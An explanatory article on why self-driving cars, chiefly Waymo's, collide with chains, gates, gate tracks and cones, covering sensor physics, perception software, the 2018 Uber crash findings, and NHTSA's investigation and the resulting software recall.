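# Why self-driving cars hit chains, gates and other unusual barriers

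## How a self-driving car decides that something is in its way

In April 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Tempe, Arizona, turned right into the entrance of a parking lot at about 2 mph. A metal chain hung across the entrance, and the front of the car ran into it.

Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10631* (2025) is a web copy of the crash form that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Waymo, which carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, reported clear weather and no injuries, only damage to the car and to the pole that held the chain. The form does not explain why the crash happened, and its single speed figure does not show whether the car was already braking.

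Self-driving cars that cope with busy traffic have hit chains and cables across driveways, the arms of parking barriers, swing gates, the low tracks on which sliding gates run, and utility poles. The list also includes barricades and lines of cones that close a lane, and damaged crash cushions, the collapsible devices that shield the end of a highway barrier and protect much less once an earlier crash has flattened them. In *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), a letter to Waymo, the regulator NHTSA complained of collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

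Two kinds of technology appear in these crashes. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits, such as a mapped area, and needs no human to watch the road. NHTSA applies the term to Levels 3 to 5 on SAE International's scale. A Level 3 system may still call on a person to take over, but a Level 4 system such as Waymo's has to reach a safe stop by itself. Driver assistance, at Level 2, steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout. When a car under driver assistance hits a barrier, both the system and the driver have missed it. Such lapses by drivers are common enough to have shaped the industry. According to Waymo (2020), the company tested a Level 3 freeway system in 2012, found that drivers trusted it too much to watch the road properly, and then committed itself to cars that need no driver.

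### From the sensors to the brakes

Companies publish outlines of their software but not the details. Details of Uber's software became public after a test car from its Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe in March 2018. A developmental automated driving system (ADS) was controlling the car, with a human operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced all the steps of the system's processing in its *Highway Accident Report*. The system is old and Uber changed it after the crash, but the order of the steps is still a useful guide.

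A self-driving car first detects objects with its sensors. Uber's car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and a ring of cameras. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and a scan produces a point cloud, the set of 3D points that reflected light back. Radar uses radio waves and also measures speed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with lidar used for geometry, cameras for signs and the colour of lights, and radar for measuring speed and for detecting objects in rain, fog or dust. A thin or low barrier may return little signal to any of these sensors.

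Fusion then merges the separate sensor streams into one picture. Uber's software ranked some ways of tracking an object above others and favoured the most recent observation. Waymo now uses a neural network for this. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs a list of objects with their attributes, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that later parts of the network are trained to use.

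The software has to mark off an object in the sensor data (detection) and name it (classification). Uber's software classified objects as vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", so a chain would have had to go into "other". Tracking connects the detections from one moment to the next so that the software can calculate the object's heading and speed. These steps make up perception, the part of the software that turns sensor data into an estimate of what is around the car.

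The car also carries a prior map, a detailed map of lanes, edges and signs that the company makes before the drive and the car uses to predict what it will find. Uber's staff made theirs by driving each route manually with the sensors recording. The map included road markings, kerbs, signals, signs, the slope and curve of the road, and fixed objects such as buildings. The software used it to draft the car's path, then altered the path to suit what the sensors detected. Waymo treats its map as one more input, which leaves the onboard computer free to process whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A good map ought to make an unexpected object such as a chain stand out. But if the map shows an open driveway where the chain now hangs, the draft path runs straight through the chain, and a later step has to change the path.

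The software next predicts where other things on the road will go. Uber's system assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of following that lane, but it assigned no goal to an object classified as "other." It treated such an object as stationary and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

The planner chooses the car's path and speed based on the perception system's output. In Waymo's cars, a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This check relies partly on the objects and road features the main model outputs, so if the model leaves out a chain, the check might well miss it too. Waymo has not published enough about the layer to settle this.

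The last step is braking, where Uber's engineers made a choice that is relevant to every later case. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false positives, in which the software reports an obstacle that isn't there or doesn't matter, because they would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. If the danger remained after that second, the car braked up to those limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

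All of these steps occurred in the crash. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds it switched between classifying her as a vehicle, "other" and a bicycle. At each switch it discarded her tracking history and predicted that she would stay where she was. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as "other" and partly in the car's lane, and the planner drew a path around her. At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle fully in the way, that path no longer worked, and the one-second hold began. The car was then travelling at 43 mph and would cover about 23 metres before impact. It needed about 27 metres to stop, even if the brakes reached a deceleration of 7 m/s² at once.

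In a parking lot, however, a car moving at 2 mph stops within 40 centimetres under the same limits. If it hits a stationary chain at that speed, weak brakes are a poor explanation, and the fault probably lies in an earlier stage of the car's processing.

### Four places where a barrier can be lost

A barrier can drop out of this process at four places, and each needs a different repair.

- *Sensing*: no usable signal reaches the software. A thin chain, for example, sends back so few laser points that nothing stands out from the noise.
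- *Recognition*: the signal is there, but the software discards it or puts it in the wrong class. It might delete the chain's few points as stray reflections.
- *Meaning*: the software recognises the object but misjudges its state or its importance, as when it takes a gate arm that is about to drop for one that will stay up.
- *Response*: the estimate is correct and the car still does the wrong thing, for instance by braking too late for a gate that it has tracked all along.

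Real cases are seldom easy to classify, but one of the clearer ones happened in Los Angeles in December 2024. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9561*, a Waymo car stopped for a closed gate arm, the arm rose to let another vehicle through, and the Waymo car then tried to proceed and collided with the arm. Since the car had stopped, it had presumably sensed and recognized the arm, at least at first. The most likely error is that it misinterpreted the arm's opening, which was meant for the other vehicle.

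In August 2024, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, was passing a metal gate that was closing. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8357* records that the car slowed and moved left, but the gate still touched a sensor at the car's front right corner. The software may have understood the gate's movement and responded poorly, or it may have misjudged how fast or how far the gate would swing. The report's narrative doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

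A third case is harder to classify because two different failures could have caused the same damage. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11174* describes a Waymo car that was driving through a gateway at 10 mph in Chandler, Arizona, in June 2025 when its underside hit the raised gate track. The sensors may have received too little signal from so low an object, or the software may have registered the track and judged it low enough to drive over.

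Companies' own explanations can be just as broad. When Waymo recalled its software over collisions with chains and gates, it attributed them to how the car detected the object or how it responded, and left the cause field empty in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

Some newer designs make the sorting harder still. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes how Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a network need not produce a list of objects, so an engineer may be unable to look up whether it labelled something "chain" or "background". Waymo, a competitor, gives this opacity as a reason for keeping such a list. The four places still apply to an end-to-end car, but finding the right one takes experiments, such as changing the chain's thickness or colour and watching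 what the car does.

### Why an object that stands still is a different problem

Much of the processing described above is designed for moving objects. A pedestrian or a car changes position between scans, which helps the system separate it from the background and gives the planner a track to use. A chain stays still, like the kerb, the hedge and the wall behind it, so the system has no movement to help it in either way.

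Nearly all static objects near a road are harmless, and a car that braked for each of them would be useless and, with traffic behind it, dangerous. Developers therefore have good reason to let the software ignore most of them. The map helps, since it already accounts for many kerbs, signs and buildings. Uber's rule for "other" objects followed the same reasoning and was sensible for a bush on the verge, but it depended heavily on judging what lay "directly" on the path. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists an earlier incident in which an Uber test car hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that stuck partly into the car's lane. Investigators gave no cause, but one would expect such a rule to fail when an object is only partly in the lane.

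Uber also dropped the one-second hold after the fatal crash, and it told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. At the time, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence that false alarms would not increase on faster, busier roads.

Gates add a complication because they can move. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which opened the agency's investigation of Waymo, refers to "stationary and semi-stationary objects such as gates and chains". A semi-stationary object is fixed in place but can change state. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8602* describes another Scottsdale case from August 2024, in which a Waymo car approached an open gate at a residential community at 10 mph. The gate began to close and struck both doors on the passenger side. The car needs to predict how a gate will move, and software that classifies gates with walls and hedges will not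 do that.

The map can also be out of date. An owner may hang a chain at closing time across an entrance that was open when the mapping car came by. In a second letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked about control devices that someone moves after the mapping, and about normally stationary objects that the software detects as moving, such as things on a trailer. NHTSA's list of incidents includes a Waymo car in Phoenix that repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree.

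In that second letter, NHTSA also counted gates and chains as traffic control devices wherever they control traffic on private property. A chain is therefore an instruction as well as an obstacle. Cones work almost entirely as instructions, because a car could often fit between two of them, so a planner that checks only for free space will make the wrong decision. Waymo gives a similar example of a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. For such scenes, the company has added a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, which can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

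### Two senses of "rare"

Engineers often call these obstacles rare, and the word covers two different things.

An object can be rare because cars seldom meet it, which depends on where and how much they drive. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* puts Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week. At that pace, Waymo's cars would meet something that turns up once in a million miles about twice a week. The crash reports cannot be used to work out how often cars meet chains, because they include only the chains that cars hit.

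An object can also be rare in the training data, the recordings from which perception software learns. How rare depends on where the developer recorded and which objects were labeled. Chains are common in parking lots, but recordings made mostly on public streets would contain few of them, and those few might be unlabeled. A closed-set detector can only assign objects to the classes it was trained on, so it has no correct class for a chain unless "chain" was one of them. Developers can add chains to the training data, even though they can't control how many property owners hang them.

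Neither sense fits cones very well. Road works are common, and in 2020 Waymo already cited a lane blocked by cones as an example of what its perception software could recognize. Yet NHTSA's 2024 list includes Waymo cars that blocked the road or stopped inside a coned-off area near a freeway detour in San Francisco. If the cars had trouble working out which part of the road the cones had closed, more pictures of cones would probably not have helped much.

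## What lidar, cameras and radar receive from a thin or low barrier

A self-driving car can stop for a chain only if its sensors receive a signal from it, and the strength of that signal depends mostly on geometry. In this illustrative example, a chain 2 cm thick hangs level across an entrance 3 m wide, 60 cm above the ground, and the car has a lidar on its roof, 1.9 m above the ground. Waymo's descriptions of its sensors give ranges and counts but not the angle between neighbouring laser beams, so the example uses the angle from lidars on general sale.

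### Where the laser beams fall

As a spinning lidar turns, each laser in its stack traces a row of points. If the rows are 0.2° apart, they are 3.5 cm apart at a distance of 10 m and 10.5 cm at 30 m. The centre line of a row would hit a chain at a random height about 57% of the time at 10 m and 19% of the time at 30 m.

Real lidars space their rows unevenly. Hesai's *OT128 User Manual* (2026), for a 128-laser sensor, lists a spacing of 0.125° in a band from about 2° above the horizontal to 6° below it, where distant traffic appears, and 0.36° or more elsewhere. Seen from the roof at 30 m, the chain is 2.5° below the horizontal, inside the fine band, and the rows are 6.5 cm apart at that distance. At 10 m the chain is 7.4° below the horizontal, outside the band, and the rows are still 6.4 cm apart, although the points along each row are three times as dense as at 30 m.

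A beam also has width and spreads as it travels. A lidar datasheet from Clearpath Robotics, a maker of mobile robots, lists a beam that leaves the sensor 19 mm wide and spreads by 0.09°, so it is about 35 mm wide at 10 m and 66 mm at 30 m. *SurfFill* (2025), a paper on repairing gaps in lidar scans, gives a spot of 40 by 25 mm at 10 m for an older Velodyne sensor. If beams that start 19 mm wide are in rows 0.2° apart, neighbouring beams just touch at 10 m, so the chain cannot fit between them. At 30 m there are gaps of about 4 cm, and a taut chain would lie entirely inside one of them in roughly 18% of positions.

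A taut, level chain is the hardest to detect. A chain that sags by 20 cm in the middle crosses about two rows at 30 m and about six at 10 m. The car's movement also helps. At 10 mph and ten scans a second, the car advances 45 cm between scans, which shifts a chain near 10 m away by about a third of a degree relative to the rows. If the chain falls between two rows in one scan, a row will probably hit it within the next few.

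### Weak and divided echoes

When a lidar beam is wider than a chain, only part of its light hits the chain, and the rest continues to whatever is behind it. At 30 m, a solid 2 cm bar across the middle of a 66 mm beam blocks about 38% of the light, and a chain with open links blocks less. *Sub-Footprint Effect Correction in FW-LiDAR Point Clouds via Intra-Footprint Target Unmixing* (2026) describes the echo as a weighted mixture of all the surfaces inside the beam, with those near the middle weighted most.

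If the next surface is close behind the chain, the two echoes merge and the lidar may report a point at an average distance, where there is nothing. Engineers call such points mixed pixels. Leica Geosystems, which makes scanners for surveyors, offers a filter that removes them, and a developer of driving software has good reason to remove them too.

If the next surface is several metres behind the chain, the lidar receives two separate echoes, and its settings determine which it reports. Hesai's sensor can report the first, the strongest or the last echo. A sensor that reports only the last would show a wall behind the chain but not the chain. By default, Hesai's sensor reports the last and the strongest echoes, or the last and the second strongest if the last is also the strongest, so it would normally report the chain's echo.

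A dark chain in a parking lot should return an echo bright enough for lidar to detect. Hesai rates its sensor at 200 m for a surface that reflects 10% of the light, with a probability of detection above 70%. The echo from a surface that fills the beam weakens with the square of the distance. Assuming Clearpath's 19 mm beam for Hesai's sensor, an equally dark bar would return about as much light at 85 m as the rated surface does at 200 m, and about 17 times as much at 30 m. Polished metal is harder to predict, because only a narrow strip of a shiny, rounded link reflects light straight back to the sensor, and the rest reflects it away.

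Measurements on power lines confirm that thin objects return few points. *Model-Based Real-Time Pose and Sag Estimation of Overhead Power Lines Using LiDAR* (Girard, Parkison and Hamelin, 2025) reports that the lidar on a drone inspection did not detect every cable consistently. Its method fits one geometric model to the whole set of cables instead of tracking each cable separately, and it tolerated up to twice as many stray points as genuine ones. A chain between two posts has a similarly predictable shape, so software designed to look for chains could probably detect one from few points. General-purpose software has no such shape to fit and may treat a handful of points in a line as noise.

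### Filters that delete sparse points

Filtering begins inside the sensor. Hesai's sensor rejects any pulse below a set intensity and records the same value for a rejected echo as for no echo. An engineer studying the recording may therefore be unable to tell a sensing failure from a filtering failure.

The car's software then removes isolated points, which often come from rain, dust or exhaust fumes. Suppose its filter deletes any point with fewer than six neighbours within 20 cm, and the points in each row are 0.2° apart. At 30 m, a point on a wall has eight neighbours, because there are rows above and below it. A point on a level chain has only the two beside it in its own row, so the filter keeps the wall and deletes the chain. The filter would keep the chain once the car was within about 19 m of it, or about 10 m if half the beams went through the chain's open links.

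A filter of this kind delays detection, but a slow car would still have time to stop. A rule about shape could do more harm. Many pipelines group nearby points into clusters and treat each cluster as a possible object. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes this method for lidars that monitor railway crossings. If the software also required each cluster to be at least 10 cm tall, it would discard a taut chain 2 cm thick at every distance.

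Owners often hang a reflective sign on a chain to make it conspicuous, but the sign can produce false lidar points around its edges, an effect known as blooming. Hesai's sensor has a filter for these points that is on by default. Both the false points and the chain beside the sign are dimmer than the sign, so a filter that relied heavily on brightness might also remove some of the chain. Waymo (2026) says it redesigned its newest lidar to avoid distortion near highly reflective signs, but gives no measurements.

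### Low tracks, the ground filter and the blind zone

Most lidar points fall on the road surface, so the software usually identifies these first and sets them aside. A simple ground filter fits a surface to the lowest points and labels everything within some height of it as ground. Choosing that height involves a trade-off. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports this trade-off on rough terrain for the standard ground filter in Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving vehicles. With one set of thresholds, the filter labelled uneven ground as obstacles, and with another it labelled small obstacles such as rocks as ground.

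Newer methods can still mistake obstacles for ground. *ACZ-GSeg* (2026) lists low kerbs, speed bumps and small obstacles among the things its first, geometric stage can mistake for ground, and adds a second stage that compares brightness and local height. Filters that follow the slope of the surface from point to point can mislabel much larger objects. *FugSeg* (2026) shows the undersides of parked trams labelled as ground, probably because their height and slope resembled those of the surrounding ground. According to *LOGOS* (2026), neural networks that assign a class to every point also tend to label kerbs and small rocks as ground.

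The raised track of a sliding gate is this kind of object. With Hesai's row spacing, at most one row from the example's roof lidar would hit the front face of a 5 cm high track at 10 m. One row is little evidence that a slightly raised strip isn't ground when the filter allows for ground height varying by a few centimetres.

Waymo cars struck such tracks in Chandler in May and June 2025, the first at 9 mph according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10863* (2025). The tracks hit the underside of the cars, so they must have stood about as high as the cars' ground clearance, typically around 15 cm for a passenger car. A filter with a 10 cm tolerance should keep an object that high on level ground. But a lower track could have touched the car if the car was pitching or the track lay at the crest of a ramp. The reports do not give the tracks' height or the ground's slope.

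A roof lidar also has a blind zone close to the car. The lowest laser in Hesai's sensor points 25° downwards, so from a height of 1.9 m it reaches the ground about 4 m away. If the sensor sits 2 m behind the front bumper, it receives nothing from the first 2 m of ground in front of the car. The chain hangs above the ground, so it stays in the sensor's field of view until it is about 80 cm from the bumper.

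Other sensors can cover this zone. Waymo (2020) describes short-range lidars at four points around its Jaguar cars, along with extra cameras for nearby objects. The Chandler collision of May 2025 involved this model. But short-range sensing also has a minimum distance. Hesai's sensor gives no distances below 30 cm, and only some of its lasers give distances between 30 cm and 1.4 m. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes robot tests in which an obstacle came closer than the lidar's minimum of about 50 cm, and the collision-avoidance software reported a free path.

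Many ordinary cars use ultrasonic sensors for parking, but these also get weak echoes from thin objects. *Saranga* (2026) tested ultrasound on a palm-sized drone among seven obstacles 1.5 to 6 cm thick. The drone succeeded in 17 of 21 trials, with physical noise reduction and a neural network to clean up the signal.

A car that detected a chain at 5 m can still avoid it after it enters the sensors' blind zone, if the software keeps the chain in its model of the scene. The risk is greatest when the earlier evidence was so weak that the software had already removed the object from the model.

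### What a camera records

A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 120° view has 32 pixels per degree, so the chain is about 3.7 pixels thick at 10 m and 1.2 pixels thick at 30 m. Waymo's newest camera has 17 megapixels, about twice as many as this one. If it covered the same view, the chain would be roughly 5.3 pixels thick at 10 m and 1.7 pixels thick at 30 m.

A camera needs contrast as well as resolution to detect a chain. When the chain is thinner than a pixel, the pixel blends it with the background, so a chain that is 0.4 pixels thick and 20% darker than the road behind it darkens the pixel by only 8%. A grey chain in front of grey asphalt may have little contrast. Low sun can reduce it further, and at night the camera depends on headlights and street lamps. Developers may also shrink images before processing to save computing time, and halving an image's width in pixels also halves the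 chain's thickness in pixels. Waymo says its newest cameras pick out details in deep shadow even under direct glare, but it publishes no test on thin objects.

*Skyshield* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a drone study, compared how well different sensors detected a steel wire 0.86 mm thick and a kite string 0.33 mm thick. A small lidar and a depth camera missed both completely. A conventional camera with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels recorded only faint traces, which background clutter easily hid. An event camera, which records changes in brightness separately at each pixel, captured both clearly with far fewer pixels. These results are weak evidence about whether a lidar would miss a chain, because the chain is more than 20 times as thick as the wire and the study gives no distances. They do show that a camera can record a thin line too faintly for software to use.

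Even a clear image does not directly give the distance to the chain. One way to measure it is stereo vision, which compares images from two cameras a known distance apart. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the depth as z = bf/d, where b is the distance between the cameras, f is the focal length in pixels and d is the disparity, the sideways shift of a point between the two images. To measure d, the software has to find the same point in both images.

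Two cameras mounted side by side cannot reliably match a horizontal line between their images. Each piece of a smooth cable looks like the piece next to it, so sliding one image sideways over the other gives an equally good match at many positions. *Event-based Stereo Visual Odometry* (2020) describes this as a weakness of all stereo methods and notes that any depths they return for such edges are usually unreliable.

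A chain's links give the software something to match, but they repeat, so it can match the wrong one. If the cameras are 30 cm apart and the links 6 cm apart, an error of one link makes a chain 10 m away appear to be 8.3 m or 12.5 m away.

Keller and Scherer (2019), in *A Stereo Algorithm for Thin Obstacles and Reflective Objects*, measured the effect on wires in five outdoor scenes by labelling the wire pixels by hand and counting how many each method detected. A standard algorithm with a horizontal camera pair detected 5% on average and none in two of the scenes. The pixels it did detect were mostly near the objects the wires were attached to. Adding a third camera, perpendicular to the horizontal pair, raised the average to 44%, and adding a neural network trained to recognise wires raised it to 53%. The images were only 640 by 460 pixels and the matching method is old, so current systems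 may do considerably better. Still, the large gain from the third camera supports the geometric explanation, because that camera removes the ambiguity along a horizontal line.

A moving car can also estimate depth from successive camera frames. As it drives forward, a chain below the camera's height moves down the image, at right angles to its own length, so the shift is easy to measure. *Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proposed using video for this reason, when the field had largely overlooked thin obstacles. *UCorr* (2025) used successive frames from a single camera to find wires and estimate their distance. Video helps less when the car is creeping, because the chain hardly moves between frames. Cars with lidar can measure the distance directly, so this matters most for camera-only cars such as Tesla's.

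### Why radar discarded stationary things

Radar measures speed from the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of waves that bounce off something moving relative to the sensor. To a moving car, everything fixed to the ground appears to approach. *RaMOD* (2026) gives a fixed object's apparent speed as v = −v_car cos θ, where v_car is the car's speed and θ is the angle between the direction of travel and the object. At 10 mph, a fixed object straight ahead approaches at 4.5 m/s, and one 30° to the side at 3.9 m/s. The speed of something that moves by itself generally doesn't fit this formula, and *RadarTrack* (2025) uses this difference to separate moving objects from stationary ones.

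Older car radars measured direction coarsely, especially up and down, so a strong stationary return from straight ahead could come from a stopped truck, a bridge, an overhead sign or a manhole cover. To avoid false positives, developers commonly suppressed stationary returns and relied on radar for moving traffic. Most research on sorting radar points into objects has also dealt only with moving ones, according to *Redefining Radar Segmentation* (2025).

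Radar also can't use speed to separate a chain from its surroundings. At 10 m, the posts at either end of a 3 m chain are 8.5° to the side, so their apparent speed differs by 0.05 m/s from the middle of the chain. Most car radars resolve speed to about 0.25 m/s, according to *SAFERad* (2025), so they measure the same speed for the chain, the posts and the wall behind them. *SAFERad* also describes a common filter that keeps the points with the strongest signal, which would favour the wall.

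Imaging radar measures direction much more finely, including height, so software can tell whether a stationary return is above the road, on it or beside it. Waymo introduced such a radar on its Jaguar cars in 2020 and said it could track objects that are "moving, barely moving, or stopped" better than traditional radar. Waymo did not publish the radar's angular resolution. If it were 1°, each cell would be 17 cm across at 10 m, fine enough to separate the chain from the ground 60 cm below it. At 85 m each cell would be 1.5 m across, so the chain and the road would fall in the same cell.

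Encouraging evidence suggests that thin metal objects return enough radar signal to be detected. Malle and Ebeid (2026), in *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance*, fitted a small drone with six radars and flew it at a disused power line with cables 10 and 20 mm thick. The front radar typically detected the cables from more than 10 m away, and the shorter-range radars from about 7 m. The drone avoided them at speeds of up to about 10 m/s. In another flight, it avoided a steel wire 1.2 mm thick.

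The radars usually registered a cable only at the point nearest the drone. A car's radar might likewise register a chain as one small object, without showing that it spans the entrance. The cables were also easier to pick out because they hung in open air, whereas a chain hangs close to the ground and often in front of parked cars. The result shows that a 2 cm metal object can return a usable signal at 10 m, but not that a car's software would distinguish it from its surroundings at that distance.

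### Whether the car could have stopped in time

Sensor limits explain a collision only if the car received too little signal while it could still stop. A car at 10 mph needs about 5 m to stop, travelling 2.2 m during a 0.5-second delay and 2.5 m while braking at 4 m/s². At 65 mph, with the same delay and braking at 6 m/s², it needs about 85 m. The table gives the figures for the 2 cm chain at these distances and two between them, assuming lidar rows 0.2° apart, Clearpath's 19 mm beam and the 3,840-pixel camera.

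| Distance | Gap between lidar rows | Width of one beam | Thickness of chain in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.7 cm | 2.7 cm | 7.3 pixels |
| 10 m | 3.5 cm | 3.5 cm | 3.7 pixels |
| 30 m | 10.5 cm | 6.6 cm | 1.2 pixels |
| 85 m | 29.7 cm | 15.3 cm | 0.4 pixels |

At 5 m the rows are closer together than the chain is thick, so at least one must strike it, and a single row across the entrance contains about 160 points. Even with the wider 0.36° spacing of Hesai's sensor at that angle, the beams would probably hit the chain within a scan or two. If a car approaches from 30 m at a steady 10 mph, its lidar completes more than 50 scans before the car is 5 m away. A lack of signal is therefore unlikely to explain why a car with several working lidars would drive into a chain at parking-lot speed, and even less likely to explain the Tempe collision at 2 mph. Filtering or a later step in the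 software is a more likely cause, although this arithmetic cannot establish what happened in a particular crash.

Whether the sensors can detect a chain in time depends on the car's speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² and is travelling at 36 mph must detect the chain from about 30 m away. At that distance, the lidar rows can miss the chain in individual scans, and the chain is little more than one pixel thick in the camera image. Even good sensors could miss a cable across a fast road, because a car travelling at 65 mph would have to detect it from 85 m away. At that distance, lidar rows only 0.125° apart have 18.5 cm gaps between them, and the chain is less than half a pixel thick.

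Barriers on freeways are rarely that thin. A pole 30 cm wide covers more than six pixels at 85 m, and because it is upright, it crosses many lidar rows. Cones and crash cushions are also wide enough for the sensors to detect in clear conditions. Unless glare, darkness, dirt or a vehicle ahead hid the object until too late, a collision with one must be explained by something other than the sensors missing it.

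Sensor limits are most plausible as the main cause of a low-speed collision when the barrier is a raised gate track. The track may return only a row or two of lidar points just above the road before it enters the blind zone near the car. Sensor limits are also a plausible main cause when a car that relies on cameras alone meets a level chain at night or against low sun, when contrast is poor and stereo gives no reliable distance.

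## Waymo's collisions with chains and gates: investigation, recall and what followed

Most of the public evidence about collisions with chains and gates comes from one federal investigation of Waymo. NHTSA examined the company's cars for 14 months, starting in May 2024. During the investigation, Waymo recalled the software that had driven its cars into these barriers.

### The investigation

NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24016, on 13 May 2024. It covered the fifth generation of Waymo's automated driving system, which about 444 cars used at the time. The opening document, NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and no injuries. NHTSA learned of the crashes from Waymo's reports under the Standing General Order and of the other five incidents from public sources.

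Ten days later, NHTSA wrote to Waymo and added nine incidents, for a total of 31. The letter lists each one by a report number or a web link and does not sort them by what the car hit. Waymo later counted seven collisions with chains or gates among them, the earliest on 4 December 2022 and the latest on 25 April 2024. In others, Waymo cars hit parked vehicles, drove into construction zones or drove towards oncoming traffic.

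For each incident, NHTSA asked Waymo for evidence that could show where the system had failed. It wanted a short explanation of the system's decisions and video starting at least 30 seconds before the event. It also wanted a rendering of the same period showing the car's planned path, its speed and the paths it predicted for other road users. If these did not fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of anything else in perception or planning that had influenced it.

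This material would quickly narrow down the cause of a chain collision. If the chain was missing from the software's picture of the scene, sensing or recognition had failed. If the chain was there and the planned path ran through it, the software had misinterpreted the chain or responded badly to it. Waymo could ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, and the recall report Waymo filed a year later includes none of this material.

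In its second letter, dated 11 June 2024, NHTSA asked for the causes and failure mechanisms behind each type of behaviour. It also asked for monthly figures for miles driven and incidents in each area from July 2021 to June 2024, with cars with and without a human supervisor counted separately. NHTSA could have used these figures to calculate the number of collisions per mile and whether it was changing.

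### Questions about gated properties and moved barriers

In its June letter, NHTSA asked how Waymo chose which private properties to map, how its cars detected and classified gated properties, and how Waymo made sure the cars drove there only with authorization. NHTSA also asked about control devices that someone moves after the mapping. That question covers a chain that an owner hangs up later, because NHTSA treats such a chain as a control device in the letter.

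These are questions and not findings. Neither letter concludes that Waymo's maps were out of date or that a map caused a collision.

Better braking alone would not be enough, because a chain is also an instruction to keep out. A car that stops at the chain and waits for it to be removed has not recognized that the lot is closed and that it should pick up its passenger somewhere else.

### How an open entrance on the map can mislead

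NHTSA's question about moved devices suggests a failure that is plausible on engineering grounds, although no filing confirms it. For example, a passenger might request a car at night from a parking lot whose entrance is open on the map but has a chain across it.

The car plans its route before its sensors can detect the entrance, and nothing on the map would route it to a different one. On arrival, it will stop only if the perception software detects the chain and the planner gives that detection priority over the map.

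The map can also affect how much evidence the software needs before it reports an obstacle. Software that combines an expectation with new evidence can use Bayes' rule:

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × (chance of the signal if there is a chain ÷ chance of the signal if there is none)

In a hypothetical example, chains hang across one in 10,000 of the entrances that the map shows as open. A faint line of lidar points appears in 95% of scans when there is a chain and, because of twigs or stray reflections, in 1% of scans when there is none. One scan with such a line raises the probability of a chain from 0.01% to only about 0.9%. A second raises it to 47% and a third to 99%.

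A lidar that scans ten times a second could collect those three scans in a third of a second, so a misleading map would cause only a short delay if the scans were independent, as the calculation assumes. They rarely are. A twig that produces a false line in one scan, for example, will usually produce it in the next. Developers who have seen many such false lines may therefore require much stronger evidence, or make the software ignore faint lines in a mapped lane. The car might then drive into a real chain that its lidar had recorded dozens of times.

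A more detailed map would reduce the problem. If one in 100 entrances has a chain across it after closing time, a single scan raises the probability of a chain to 49%. A map that recorded opening hours, or just the two posts, could make the software more likely to treat a faint line between the posts as a chain. But mapping the posts could also do harm. If the software predicts laser returns from the posts, it might attribute the ends of the chain to them and discard the few points left in the middle.

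It is uncertain how far any of this applies to Waymo. The company treats its map as only one input, and its recall report does not mention maps. The only remedy the report describes is a software update.

### The recall

Waymo filed recall 25E-034 on 12 May 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) covers 1,212 cars and gives the share with the defect as 100%, because all of them had run the same software, whether or not they had hit anything. The affected versions dated from March 2022 until a new release on 7 November 2024.

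The recall required no work on any car because Waymo had already installed the new release on the whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. Waymo owned all the affected cars, so there were no customers to notify. On 1 May 2025 its Safety Board decided to recall the older software to meet the company's reporting obligations. NHTSA acknowledged the filing the next day in a letter, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025). It reminded Waymo to submit eight quarterly status reports but did not ask for any test of the new software.

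Waymo told NHTSA about nine more collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between 28 February and 11 December 2024, which brought the total to 16. The last one happened partway through the rollout of the new software, and Waymo does not state whether that car already had it. Public crash reports leave out the day of the month, so an outsider cannot tell whether this collision was the one with a gate arm in Los Angeles that December.

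In its short description of the defect, Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. The "or" may mean that different collisions had different causes, or that Waymo chose not to specify one.

The phrase is weak evidence about what happened inside the software, partly because companies word such filings with legal consequences in mind. Taken literally, it implies that the cars detected the barriers in every case. That would rule out a complete lack of signal, which is already unlikely for a car with several lidars at parking-lot speed. But "manner" is broad enough to cover a chain that the software detected too late, reported with too little confidence or assigned to the wrong class.

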